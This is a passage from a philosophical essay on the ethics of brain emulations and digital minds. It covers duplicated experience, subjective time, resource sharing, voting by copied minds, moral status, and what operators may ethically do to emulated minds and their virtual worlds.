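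Counting digital minds also requires deciding which systems to include. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) counts systems with observable traits that make them look like candidates for moral status, because those traits are easier to check than moral status itself. The count will be too high if many of these candidates feel nothing.

### Two identical runs of one brain

Ordinary copies soon have different experiences, but a programmer could prevent this. If two reliable computers start the same brain model and the same virtual world from the same state, with no random inputs, they will always go through the same steps. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, asks whether the two runs then contain two experiences that feel alike (Duplication) or a single experience with two physical bases (Unification). This is a different question from whether the copies are the same person,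 since one person might have two experiences at once.

Bostrom argues for Duplication partly from ethics. If Unification were true, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain, so pain would be no reason to object to the copying. The problem is worse if the universe is infinite, as it may well be, because chance would then produce every possible human brain state somewhere. Every possible pain would already exist, and under Unification nobody could add to it or reduce it.

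His other main argument is that Unification would undermine scientific evidence. Astronomers measure the temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang as about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. If that is the true figure, some deluded observers in an infinite universe will still read 3.1, but far more will read 2.7, so a reading of 2.7 is good evidence. Under Unification, each exact experience would occur only once, however many brains had it. Wrong readings would then be as common as right ones, and a reading would be no evidence of the true temperature.

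Bruno Marchal (2008), in *Re: Bostrom Paper*, a message to a mailing list, called the argument from ethics "wishful thinking". The argument does seem to move from "this would be terrible for morality" to "this is false". Bostrom defends it by saying that the dispute would be merely verbal without its consequences for ethics and evidence, so those consequences are part of what the two views mean. Marchal himself answers that all experiences occur but some histories are rarer than others. This may rescue ethics, but only by reintroducing something very like a count.

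The case for Unification comes from the philosopher Arnold Zuboff (1990), who imagines a scientist exchanging matching quarters of two brains on opposite sides of a room, one quarter at a time. No single exchange seems to move you to the other side, yet by the end all your original matter is there. Zuboff concludes that you must have been on both sides all along. Bostrom answers that there were two streams of experience at every moment, whichever brain we call yours. This is enough to defend Duplication, but it doesn't solve the puzzle about identity.

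A better reply is that there are two experiences, but the extra one doesn't matter much. *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* describes a case in which all of humanity lives in a simulation with 100 identical copies spread across the universe. Suppose the operators can either keep one copy running for certain or accept a 1 per cent chance of keeping all 100 and otherwise lose everything. If every copy counts in full, the options are equally good on average. Most people would surely keep the one copy, which suggests that the other 99 add little.

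Caution could also explain that choice, because many people would make the same one if the 100 simulations held different people. The reply is also much weaker when applied to pain. If a fire is about to burn 100 identical ems and a technician can disconnect the pain receptors of 99, it would be callous to say that there is hardly any point because the last one will feel the pain anyway. Identical copies may add little knowledge, art or unfinished plans to the world, but they very probably add suffering. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, take the simpler view that two runs contain twice as much experience as one, whether good or bad.

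### Split wires and spare computers

If two computers contain two experiences, it should be possible to say when one becomes two. Bostrom imagines a computer made of copper wire that is running an em, and splits it lengthwise:

1. Current flows along each wire as the program runs.
2. Someone imagines a plane down the middle of every wire. No current happens to cross it.
3. Someone slides a thin insulating sheet into that plane, and does the same for every logic gate and memory cell.
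4. Someone pulls the two halves apart and adjusts the power, leaving two complete computers.

Bostrom concludes that the second experience begins when the insulation is placed between the halves. Imagining a plane between them changes nothing, and by the last step they are already independent. Before the insulation goes in, a blockage in the upper half of a wire would divert current through the lower half. Afterwards, each half would respond only to its own inputs.

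This also deals with a puzzle from the forum discussion *Are multiple uploads equivilant to extra life?*, where a commenter compares two identical runs with one run on transistors of twice the size. The bigger transistors contain as much material as two ordinary sets, but their halves can't act separately, so there is only one run. Awkwardly, the sheet doubles the pain without changing anything that happens in the wires, since no current was crossing the plane anyway. It changes only what would have happened if something had gone wrong. Anyone who thinks that computation produces experience probably has to accept something like this, because what would have happened is also what separates a working program from a recording of one.

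The insulation could be added one component at a time. Bostrom thinks that doubling a single logic gate adds no experience, since a gate is too simple to have any. As the separate stretches of circuit get longer, they eventually become large enough to support experience on their own, and fragments of a second stream appear.

Engineers sometimes make a machine more reliable by running three computers side by side and taking the majority result. An em might well run on such a system. By Bostrom's reasoning, there is one stream of experience if the computers compare results after every operation, because none runs independently for long, but if they compare only once per subjective hour, there are three streams for most of that hour. An engineer who made the comparisons less frequent to save time could therefore triple the amount of pain in a toothache without the em or anyone else noticing.

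Bostrom's strangest case is a computer built from unreliable logic gates. Suppose each gate gives the right output with 99 per cent probability, and by luck a whole run comes out exactly right. The program would produce one mind if the gates were perfectly reliable and none if they were purely random, even if the random outputs happened to be correct. Bostrom sees no sensible point between these extremes for a sudden jump, so he suggests that the amount of experience varies smoothly with the gates' reliability. A machine might then contain 0.85 of a mind. It would have less experience in the way that one person's headache is less than two people's, but the experience would be no dimmer or vaguer.

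This gives Chalmers's opponents another answer to his argument about gradual neuron replacement. A patient's experience could shrink in quantity while red went on looking exactly as red as before, so the patient would not be wrong about how anything looked. In practice, such fractional minds would hardly ever arise. If each operation is 99 per cent reliable, a run of a thousand comes out entirely right about once in 23,000 attempts, and an em needs vastly more operations than that. Commercial computers correct their errors, which would keep the quantity of experience in each em extremely close to a whole number.

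### Replaying a recorded life

One way to replay an em's day is to restore its saved state from that morning, supply the same inputs and run the computation again. If Duplication is true, this produces the whole day's experience a second time. An engineer who reruns an em's worst afternoon forty times to find a software fault would then cause forty more bad afternoons, though the em that resumes work the next day would remember only one.

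The other way is to store every state of the brain model as it runs and later read the states back in order. The playback doesn't calculate each state from the one before. Bostrom doesn't discuss recordings, but he considers a faulty computer whose broken parts give the right outputs by accident, and he judges that it only mimics the program. A playback resembles that computer, because its parts would show the same outputs whatever their inputs were. It should therefore contain no new experience. The engineer looking for the fault should work from the stored states whenever they are enough.

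### Speed and moral weight

A kilo-em whose hand burns for one calendar minute experiences nearly 17 subjective hours of pain. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) think that subjective time is the right measure of how much a longer life benefits an em, and most people would probably say the same about pain.

In *Welfare and Felt Duration*, Mogensen disagrees. He finds that no plausible account of what it means for time to feel longer explains why it should matter. On one theory, time seems to slow down when your thoughts speed up compared with events around you, as they did for a student who felt that the car took five minutes to stop after its steering failed at 60 miles an hour. But a pain seems no worse just because your thoughts race while you have it.

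On another theory, experience comes in separate frames, like a film, and time feels longer when there are more of them. Mogensen doubts that dividing the same pain into more frames makes it worse. Extra frames might add pain if there were unconscious gaps between frames, because they would fill some of those gaps. But if a frame lasts *x* milliseconds and a gap *y*, filling every gap multiplies the pain by at most 1 + *y*/*x*. If frames and gaps are equally long, the pain could at most double, far less than a thousandfold increase.

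The best argument for subjective time is a thought experiment about a woman called Simone. Tiny probes record all her neural activity from birth to death, and a computer later runs her life again in exact detail, sometimes in under an hour and sometimes over decades. Each run performs the same computation, and none seems faster or slower from the inside. Many people infer that all the runs are equally good for whoever lives them.

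Mogensen replies that we can't call two runs indistinguishable until we decide which moments to compare. The runs are very different if we match moments by clock time, and matching them by subjective time assumes the conclusion. It also isn't enough that some way of matching the moments makes them all look alike. He imagines a mind with almost no memory that feels one unchanging pain for either one second or two. Every moment of the shorter pain can be matched with an identical moment of the longer one, but the longer pain is surely worse.

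His reply is clever, but with an em we can count the seconds of brain activity the program has simulated, which we can't do for the simple mind in his example. At a given speed, a two-second pain involves twice as much simulated activity as a one-second pain, while fast and slow runs of Simone's life involve the same amount. Measuring pain by clock time instead has a very odd result. An operator could make an em's burn a thousand times less bad by running the em a thousand times faster, although it would scream just as long by its own reckoning and remember the same ordeal. Still, Mogensen is right that nobody has explained why simulated time should be what counts.

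This doubt matters much more for slow ems than for fast ones. Suppose someone is 80 per cent confident in subjective time and 20 per cent in clock time, and that the two can be put on one scale. A clock hour of pain for a kilo-em then counts as about 800 hours instead of 1,000. A calendar year of pain for a retired em running at a thousandth of human speed lasts under nine subjective hours, but counts as about 1,760 hours, 200 times as much. Operators who are unsure which measure is right should therefore hesitate to assume that a slow em's problems can wait.

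### Minds that gain more from each resource

Shulman and Bostrom argue that fast, cheap digital minds raise a problem about how to share resources. They call a being a "super-beneficiary" if it is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being, and a "super-patient" if its moral status is higher than a human's. They start from Nozick's "utility monster", an imaginary creature that gains so much from everything it receives that a utilitarian would have to give it everything.

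"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" lists nine ways in which digital minds might gain more well-being than we do. Some involve redesigning minds, for example to feel pleasures as intense as the worst human pains. (Evolution made our worst pains stronger than our best pleasures because a few seconds in a fire can end all chance of having children, while no single meal improves that chance nearly as much.) A faithful em would have ordinary human pleasures, so it would have to surpass us mainly through copying, speed and needing fewer resources. These could be enough. If the energy that supports one human for a month supported ten digital minds for a year, it would sustain 120 times as much life.

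*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* argues that Shulman and Bostrom conflate two ways of outweighing other claims. A single being that gains enormously from a loaf of bread has a strong claim to it. A million copies who each gain a little have many ordinary claims, which can't be added together under some moral theories. This objection is fair about copying, but it doesn't apply to speed, because one em with more hardware could live a thousand subjective years in a calendar year.

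An ordinary welfare state would face this problem even if nobody in it were a utilitarian. Suppose a country pays each of its 10 million people a basic income of $20,000, which costs $200 billion. If 990 million ems arrive with an equal claim, the same budget gives everyone $200. Ems might be able to live on that, but humans would starve. According to Shulman and Bostrom, the country could avoid this only by favouring humans over beings with at least equal status and greater need, or by limiting copying.

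They suggest a compromise in which super-beneficiaries receive 99.99 per cent of all resources and humans 0.01 per cent. A utilitarian would lose almost nothing. Humans could still be very rich, but only if digital minds made the economy astronomically larger. The human share of today's $200 billion would be $2 each, so the economy would have to grow ten-thousandfold to bring them back to $20,000 each.

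### Voting when voters can copy themselves

A voting rule doesn't have to allocate votes by moral weight. An em with a thousandth of a vote could still feel pain as intensely as one with a full vote. Voting rules also have to withstand exploitation, so each proposal should be tested against someone who makes copies to win.

Hanson says that a rule of one em, one vote "works badly". Suppose Marta's side is about to lose a referendum by 500 votes. Under this rule, she can start 1,000 spurs on polling day and end them an hour later. If an em costs $20,000 a year to run, as the contract lawyer did, the 1,000 votes cost her about $2,300. Her opponents can do the same, so the richer side wins.

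He thinks that weighting votes by speed might work. A kilo-em would have 1,000 votes and a human-speed em would have one. Because an em's cost is roughly proportional to its speed, Marta would get the same number of votes for about the same money from one kilo-em as from 1,000 human-speed copies, so copying would give her no special advantage. Weighting votes by speed also seems somewhat fair. A commenter in the forum discussion *Ideas wanted* points out that an em running at ten times human speed lives through forty subjective years of a four-year government.

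But Marta could rent extra speed for an hour on polling day. To prevent this, the rule would have to use each em's average speed over, say, the previous year, which would raise the price of 1,000 votes to $20 million. Officials would need to know how fast everyone had been running all year, which may be why Hanson warns that speed-weighted voting requires intrusive monitoring. Another commenter says the rule would still give more power to the rich if speed is for sale. It would also let 1,000 kilo-ems outvote 900,000 biological humans.

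Shulman and Bostrom suggest that people who copy themselves might have to share their own vote with the copies. Marta and her 1,000 spurs would then have one vote between them, so she would gain nothing by copying herself. But the rule should count only copies she had agreed to, because otherwise a political enemy could steal her scan and make 1,000 copies to reduce her vote to almost nothing. The rule is also harsh on copies who have led separate lives for decades, since a clan of a million would have only as much say as one person who had never been copied.

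Another proposal in the forum discussion is to make new copies wait to vote until they have grown apart from the original, as children wait 18 years. A wait measured in subjective time would hardly delay Marta, because a kilo-em lives through 18 years in less than a week, but a wait in calendar time could outlast Hanson's whole em era. Requiring a measured amount of difference might be no better, since Marta could choose or train copies who had different hobbies but agreed about the referendum.

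Giving each clan one vote would mean that nobody could gain votes by copying themselves, but Marta could pay strangers to be scanned and start new clans. Small clans would also have far too much power relative to large ones. Hanson expects shifting coalitions of clans to dominate em politics in any case, with high lobbying costs.

The remaining option is to control copying itself. Bostrom and Shulman argue that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, a democracy must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the production of such minds. They also suggest limiting the political power of illegal copies, so that there is less reason to make them. That limit would stop Marta, but it would punish copies for something they may not have chosen, and a commenter on the forum fears an underclass without rights. Another commenter proposes that an illegal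 copy should receive its maker's property and rights, and that the maker should lose them. A third replies that this might not deter an em who cares as much about the copy as about itself.

Shared votes seem the least bad starting point, because they remove the electoral advantage of copying without requiring anyone to monitor every computer. A copy's share could then grow with the calendar years it has lived apart, up to a full vote. A patient faction could still make copies decades before an election, but it would have to pay for their hardware until then, and some of them might no longer support the faction when they voted.

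## Deciding what may be done to an em and to its world

In *Reality+*, Chalmers imagines an intelligence agency that wants to know how people react to torture, so it creates simulated humans with working simulated brains and tortures them instead. Chalmers thinks the natural reaction is that whether this is acceptable depends on the simulated humans' mental lives. The experiment is horrific if they suffer, but it may be acceptable if they feel nothing, although one might wonder about the people who volunteered to run it.

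Most of what an operator could do to an em, such as running it at half speed or restoring it from an earlier backup, is less extreme than torture but has no exact human equivalent. To judge these acts, we need some idea of why an em's interests would count morally.

### What gives an em moral status

Chalmers asks whether you should divert a runaway trolley that is about to kill one conscious human if it would then kill five zombies, meaning beings almost exactly like us that have no experiences. Most people he has polled would kill the zombies, which suggests that consciousness matters a good deal, though other things may matter too. Some people would sacrifice one conscious chicken to save a whole planet of zombies, and Chalmers admits that he wavers on that case. He still concludes that a being has at least some moral status if and only if it has a capacity for consciousness.

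The philosopher Peter Singer sets a narrower condition, that a being's interests count only if it can suffer or enjoy things. His view goes back to Jeremy Bentham in the eighteenth century. Chalmers tests it with "Vulcans", a more extreme version of the unemotional Mr Spock in *Star Trek*. His Vulcans see, hear and think, and may want to advance science or raise a family, but they never feel pleasure, pain or any other emotion. On Singer's view, it would be permissible to kill a Vulcan to save an hour on the way to work. Chalmers calls this monstrous. The killing might be wrong only because the Vulcan wants to go on living, so Chalmers also imagines one that doesn't care whether it lives or dies. He thinks killing that one would be monstrous too.

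The first Vulcan is a strong counterexample, but the second is less convincing. It is hard to imagine someone who has a lifelong research project and doesn't mind dying before finishing it. Without the project, only a stream of sights and sounds that matter to nobody is left, and many people will have no firm view about ending it. People's reaction to Chalmers's example may therefore depend partly on the Vulcan's goals.

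This dispute makes little difference to a faithful em. If it is conscious, it has the original's pleasures, pains and plans, so it is protected under both views. But suppose an owner edits an em so that it can no longer enjoy or suffer anything. Singer could object to the edit, which takes away all the em's future happiness, but would have no objection on the em's behalf to whatever the owner did next. A law based on Singer's view would therefore give owners a reason to remove their ems' feelings, so a law that protected anything conscious would be safer.

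### Whether the material makes a moral difference

In *Ethical Principles in the Creation of Artificial Minds* (2001), Bostrom wrote that it is morally irrelevant whether someone runs on silicon or biological tissue, if this doesn't affect how they function or what they experience. He compared "carbon-chauvinism" to racism. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, by Bostrom and Yudkowsky, made this into the Principle of Substrate Non-Discrimination. As Bostrom and Shulman state it, two beings have the same moral status if they function the same way, have the same conscious experience, and differ only in what they are made of.

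The principle applies only if an em has the same experiences as a human. Seth doubts that an em on an ordinary computer would have experiences, so he could accept the principle completely and still deny that such an em has any moral status. The principle does rule out agreeing that an em feels exactly what a human feels but giving its pain less weight because it is a machine.

In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza similarly argue that if one being deserves more consideration than another, there must be some relevant difference between them. Chalmers argues against the idea that ordinary humans matter more because they live in the original, unsimulated world. He supposes that we are the ones in a simulation. Few of us would then agree that our simulators could kill five of us to save one of themselves.

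Bostrom and Shulman mention a possible exception. Some philosophers think relationships can raise a being's moral status, which would explain why we treat babies and pets better than their mental abilities alone might justify. Applied to ems, this idea has the unpleasant result that an em with a loving human family would matter more than an identical copy that a company had started that morning, even though the copy would have nobody to speak up for it.

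Equal moral status doesn't always require equal treatment. Suppose a fire threatens a human and an em that made a backup an hour ago. Although the em's life is worth no less, a firefighter should normally save the human first, because the em could be restored with only an hour of experience lost, while the human would die.

### Sandberg's rule

Sandberg's *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014) proposed a "principle of analogy" for people who have to act before anyone knows which theory of consciousness is right. The rule, as reported in BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*, is to accept that an emulation may have whatever mental life the original had, and to treat it as one would treat the original. People can follow this rule without believing that the emulation is conscious.

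The first cases will probably be animals. In Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*, Sandberg imagines a researcher who puts on virtual-reality gloves, reaches into a simulated cage and pinches an emulated rat's tail. Under his rule, the researcher needs as good a reason for this as for pinching a living rat. An emulated worm or insect would get much less protection, because even strict laboratories place few restrictions on experiments with invertebrates. Sandberg also told Live Science that someone who pinches an emulated mouse acts on "the same cruel impulse" as someone who pinches a real one. This second objection concerns the researcher's character, so it would apply even if the mouse felt nothing.

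Sandberg would drop the assumption if there were evidence against it, most simply electrical activity inside the model that looks nothing like the animal's. Activity like an epileptic seizure might also suggest that there is no consciousness, though he finds this case more worrying. Such evidence needs careful handling, because an early emulation is likely to run badly and could still be suffering. The rule would be dangerous if a laboratory could escape it by making a less accurate emulation.

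Emulated animals have a large advantage over living ones because researchers could give them perfect painkillers. Sandberg suggests leaving out the signals that correspond to pain. Unlike a drug, this wouldn't wear off or damage the liver. But an emulated rat could still be frightened or lonely, and a laboratory studying pain could not use the method. In *The Interests of Digital Minds*, Bostrom (2018) suggests adapting the "three Rs" of animal research, which tell scientists to replace animals where they can, use fewer of them, and reduce the suffering of the rest. With emulations, using fewer might mean running an experiment once and studying the recording instead of running it a hundred times.

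Early human emulations raise harder problems. io9's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* quotes the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who compares the first conscious machines to human infants deliberately engineered with mental and emotional deficits. He argues that no ethics committee would approve creating such infants, but machines with similar defects would have nobody on the committee to represent them. This is a powerful objection to starting with humans. Developers could answer part of it by waiting until they can reliably emulate many kinds of animals, but some faults may appear only in a human brain model.

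Sandberg admits that his rule could be expensive. Under it, switching off an emulation is wrong if withdrawing life support from a human in the same condition would be wrong. He foresees a growing number of emulation "patients" that use significant resources, teach researchers nothing and have no realistic chance of a cure. If a laboratory had produced 1,000 of them, and each cost $20,000 a year to run, like the contract lawyer in the earlier example, it would have to spend $20 million a year on them. If none of them felt anything, that money would be wasted, and some of it might have gone to living patients.

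Pausing would avoid most of this harm. An operator can pause a suffering emulation for fifty years and keep open the chance of a repair, which doctors can't do with a human patient. It would therefore be a mistake to keep a damaged and possibly terrified emulation running just because a hospital couldn't pause a patient. Bostrom compares the situation to that of two pest exterminators who hear what may be knocking from inside a sealed building. They don't need to be certain that somebody is there before they delay the gas, especially if checking is easy.

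The rule can also lead people to do too little. Sandberg himself says that software might experience something worse than suffering as we know it. A carer who assumed that an emulation had only the original's needs could easily miss this.

### What an operator could do to the brain model

To pause an em, an operator stores its current state and stops computing the next one. The em feels nothing during the pause and, unlike a patient under anaesthetic, doesn't age. But it may miss a deadline or a friend's wedding. If a kilo-em is paused for an hour while its friends keep running at kilo-em speed, they live through almost six weeks without it. The usual reasoning about sedating people applies fairly well, so an operator may pause an em if it agrees, or in an emergency if it can't be asked. A pause with no planned end has no parallel in sedation. An em that is never restarted has lost as much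 as a deleted one, so whoever pauses it should set aside money and instructions for restarting it.

A slowed em goes through the same states, but the computer takes longer over each one, so everyone else seems to the em to have sped up. If an em runs at a thousandth of human speed and takes what feels to it like two seconds to answer a question, a human caller has to wait 33 minutes. Sandberg has therefore asked, according to io9, whether emulations should have "time-rate rights", such as a right to run in real time so that they can take part in human society. Among ordinary wrongs, slowing an em down is closest to exile. Human speed may be the wrong standard, though. In one of Hanson's cities, where most workers run about a thousand times faster than humans, an em at human speed would be as cut off as the slowed em is from us. A right to keep up with one's own friends and colleagues would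 be fairer but could cost a thousand times as much.

Restoring a backup replaces the brain model's present state with an earlier one. This can rescue an em whose present state has already been destroyed by a fault, but if the em was running normally, it erases everything the em has learned, decided and felt since the backup. *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) gives many examples in its story of Emma, a fictional emulation built from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. Emma is a composite and so not strictly an em, but a company could treat an em in the same way. Her makers restore her to an earlier state when she gets tired, because this costs them less than letting her sleep. For office work, they choose a state in which she believes she has just woken from a nap and returned from a nice holiday. When she makes a choice they dislike, they erase her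 memory of it, adjust her and test her again.

Restoring an em to an earlier saved state can erase its memory of a bad afternoon, but the afternoon still happened. If a dentist hurt a patient and then gave her a drug to remove the memory, we would think the dentist had wronged her twice. Restoration also destroys evidence, because an em can't complain about something it doesn't remember. Operators should therefore have to log every restoration, and someone outside the operator's company should be able to read the log.

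Deleting an em completely means erasing its present state and all its backups. If the em is conscious, the usual reasons against killing apply. The company that made Emma might plead self-defence, since a badly behaved emulation could be dangerous. Bradley and Saad reply that the early Emmas were too confused to threaten anyone, and that the later ones were dangerous only because the company chose to create them. The company might instead argue that the Emmas were so miserable that ending their lives was a kindness, but this would hardly clear it of wrongdoing, since it caused their misery.

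Deletion may be right if the em asks for it. Hanson expects that ems will usually have a right to suicide. An em would need more help with this than a human does, because someone would have to find and erase its archives. Even then, the em could never be sure that no stolen copy survived.

Slow retirement is often a cheap alternative to deletion. At a thousandth of human speed, the $20,000 lawyer costs $20 a year. But the total can be large when a firm makes many spurs. Hanson's plumber had a thousand new copies working each day for twenty years, about 7.3 million in all, and retiring them at $20 each would cost $146 million a year. A firm that had to offer every spur retirement would probably make far fewer, and perhaps it should, if many of them turn out to want it. Storing them paused would cost much less, but a spur that wants to go on living may not accept this.

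An operator edits an em by changing the connections or settings in its brain model. An edit can resemble medicine or brainwashing, depending on its purpose and who asked for it. Marta might want an edit that stops her migraines, but not one that stops her objecting to unpaid overtime. She may approve of either edit afterwards, however, because an edit can also change what she approves of. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that an earlier saved state should be able to veto a change after seeing its effects. Technicians would save Marta, edit a copy, let the copy live for a while, and then start the saved Marta and ask her opinion. This is much better than asking only the edited em. But a frightened person may reject a change that would have done her good, and if Marta says no, the edited copy may still want to go on living.

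Copying an em without consent only reads the original's brain model, so the original might never find out. Sandberg, quoted in Chomanski's *Sims and Vulnerability* (2022), calls illicit copying an undetectable violation. The main victim is the copy, who goes to sleep at home and wakes up held by a thief. Bostrom and Shulman say that software piracy could then be "tantamount to kidnapping and human trafficking". Hanson calls the crime mind theft and expects it to inspire moral outrage and charities for its victims. He thinks most ems will fear torture, slavery, exposed secrets and the loss of what they have invested in their skills, although some will let anybody copy and run them.

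The law on stolen goods would handle mind theft badly. Police return stolen cars to their owners and can destroy pirated films, but they can't return a stolen copy of Marta to the original Marta as property, and destroying the copy would kill the person they came to rescue. The copy needs somewhere to live and a share of her old life, which the original may not want to give up.

An operator can force an em to work without changing its brain model, by threatening it with pain or refusing to run it unless it works. The moral reasons against slavery apply to ems with little adjustment, whether or not slavery would be profitable in Hanson's world. Bostrom and Shulman would forbid using an AI for work without its informed consent if it is capable of giving that consent. They add that consent isn't always enough, because someone may have engineered it, or one unusually compliant individual might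 copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass. Emma, for example, would say she enjoys filing taxes, but only after her makers had used fear and anxiety to train unwanted thoughts out of her.

An owner might defend all this by saying that the em's life is good overall and that nobody would have created it on better terms. Bradley and Saad call this the offsetting reply. They answer with an example from Schwitzgebel, who says he couldn't justify stealing $1,000 from a colleague by pointing out that he had once helped her get a large pay rise. Copying further weakens the reply, because the em who suffers in testing and the em who enjoys a pleasant life afterwards may be different individuals, in which case the second em's pleasant life doesn't compensate the first.

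### What an operator could do to the world model

Operators change a world model by editing its objects or the rules that update them. Repainting a virtual flat needs about as much permission as repainting a physical one, but a virtual landlord can also make changes that no ordinary landlord could, such as suddenly turning a street into a corridor with no doors. An operator who is banned from editing an em to make it obedient might instead take away its friends, books and windows until it gave in, so rules that protect the brain model need to cover isolation and confinement too. Sandberg also worried about neglect, since a virtual environment might be too boring to live in.

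Before shutting a world down, the operator has to pause or move the inhabitants, or their brain models will keep running without input. The nearest ordinary case is a government that floods a valley to make a reservoir. It owes the residents notice, new homes and a chance to object. Unlike the government, the operator can save the world to a file and reopen it later, so destroying it for good is harder to excuse. Schwitzgebel and Garza, whom Chomanski quotes, think that someone who manages a simulated world has "the obligations of a god", because that person can cause disasters there, resurrect the dead and go back to an earlier save point.

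A simulated world can be run without deceiving its inhabitants. An em that knows it lives in a virtual city is no more deceived by its view than we are by a photograph. Dainton thinks the objection to deception is strongest against simulations of whole civilisations, whose creators would mislead billions of people for thousands of subjective years. It is weakest when people deceive themselves for fun. He imagines someone with a tiring job in the twenty-second century who chooses to spend a couple of days believing that they live in England during the Napoleonic Wars, which does not seem to wrong anyone.

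Hanson's ems fall between these cases. He predicts that they will agree to be placed occasionally in simulations that they can't distinguish from reality at the time. An employer might use one to test whether an accountant would take a bribe. The accountant would know that such tests happen but not when, much as hotel staff know that some guests may be inspectors. Hanson thinks that an em in any unusual situation will suspect a test and so be especially loyal and reliable.

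A small calculation shows why. Suppose a share *q* of the accountant's apparent chances to steal are tests. It gains *G* if it steals in reality and loses *L* if it steals in a test. Even if it is sure to get away with a real theft, stealing pays on average only when

(1 − *q*) × *G* > *q* × *L*

If nine in ten chances to steal are tests, theft is worthwhile for an em only when the gain is more than nine times the penalty. Simulated tests cost much less than real thefts, so employers could run a great many.

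An em's consent to honesty tests has limits. Emma's makers let her believe that she had escaped into the real world, and put her through betrayal and bereavement to see whether her goals would change. An em that had agreed to be offered a few fake bribes would have good reason to be furious if its employer faked its husband's death. The agreement should say what kinds of event a test may include and require the employer to reveal the test afterwards. If a separate copy of the em takes the test, the agreement should also say what happens to that copy, because deleting it at the end would be much more serious than deceiving it. If every employer demands such tests, an em that refuses them may be unable to earn a living, which makes its agreement less free than it looks.

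### Whether a life in a computed world can be good

Even an honest and considerate operator might be giving ems an inferior kind of life, and the usual argument for this is Nozick's experience machine. Nozick's main objection to such machines was "their living of our lives for us", which does not apply to a world where ems make their own decisions. Dainton adds that a simulated life worth somewhat less than an ordinary one may still be well worth living, so its lower value would not make it wrong to create.

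Chalmers goes further in the Future of Life Institute's *David Chalmers on Reality+* (2022), where he says that virtual things are real. A virtual tree, in his view, is a digital object that exists whether or not you believe in it and can affect you. He also thinks that events in a virtual world really happen and that people can lead meaningful lives there.

Champagne (2024) disagrees in *The Virtual isn't Real*. He accepts that a simulation might be impossible to tell from reality at a given moment, but argues that five differences would remain. Someone has to program the regularities of a virtual world, whereas we discover those of the physical world. The physical world is older than any machine and will outlast them all. A virtual meal can't feed a living body. And a simulation is an artefact, so a holographic tiger is a kind of hologram, not a kind of tiger. Champagne also denies that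 virtual objects act on one another. When a digital branch "supports" a digital bird, the computer is producing both, just as a power station supplies two houses without either house supplying the other.

Champagne may be right about the bird, but an em's life could still be good. Two ems who quarrel and make up in a virtual café really do quarrel and forgive each other, though their coffee may be less than real. If the ems are conscious, their feelings are real too. A novel written at a virtual desk can be as good as any other. Someone whose life's ambition is to climb the physical Everest would lose something by climbing a virtual copy, but few of the things people care about most depend on the physical world in this way.

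His other differences matter more in practice. A biosim that forgets the physical world will starve, and an em likewise depends on electricity and cooling that nothing in its own world can supply. Machines eventually fail, and whoever controls the settings can change the weather or the walls. An em can therefore have a good life and still be in a precarious position, though the danger doesn't make a pleasant day in the virtual city any less pleasant.

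### Law and the power of the operator

Ems would start with very little legal protection. According to Bostrom, Britain requires licences for experiments on living vertebrates and on cephalopods, such as octopuses. The project, the premises and each researcher all need one, and applicants have to weigh the harm against the benefits. An emulated mouse is not a living vertebrate in any ordinary sense, so a laboratory could probably run painful experiments on it without a licence. In the United States, Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws against granting legal personhood to artificial intelligence. No ems exist, so no court has had to decide whether these laws would cover them, but a judge could easily read them that way.

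Proposals for such rights are older than these state laws. In 2010, the io9 writer suggested that conscious human emulations should have a right not to be shut down, edited or experimented on against their will, a right to decide whether to copy themselves, and a right to see their own source code. Enforcing these rights would mean inspecting private computers, where someone could imprison a mind without anyone noticing. Bostrom and Shulman propose something like child protective services. The inspector could be a digital mind that reports any crime and then erases its memories of the visit to preserve privacy. If the inspector is conscious, the rules on erasing memories apply to it too.

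Chomanski thinks the design of institutions matters more than the virtue of individual operators. He imagines a genie who offers to turn a frozen embryo into a child, on condition that a man called Balthasar gets a device that can change the child's personality or kill it at the press of a button. Balthasar could accept if everyone were perfectly just, because he would never misuse the device, but he should refuse if everyone were cruel. Real people are somewhere in between, so whether he should accept depends on what would stop him from pressing the button.

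Chomanski, following the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis, counts you as vulnerable to someone if you can't flourish without something that only they can supply and that they are free to withhold. An em needs computing power, which at first may come from a single company. It would be less vulnerable if it could move to any of several independent hosts, and Chomanski favours competing institutions over one central authority for this sort of reason. Competition would help a healthy em with savings, but it would do much less for a damaged emulation that can't ask to leave, or for an em whose host refuses to release its file. They would need somebody outside the company who could exercise the right to move on their behalf.
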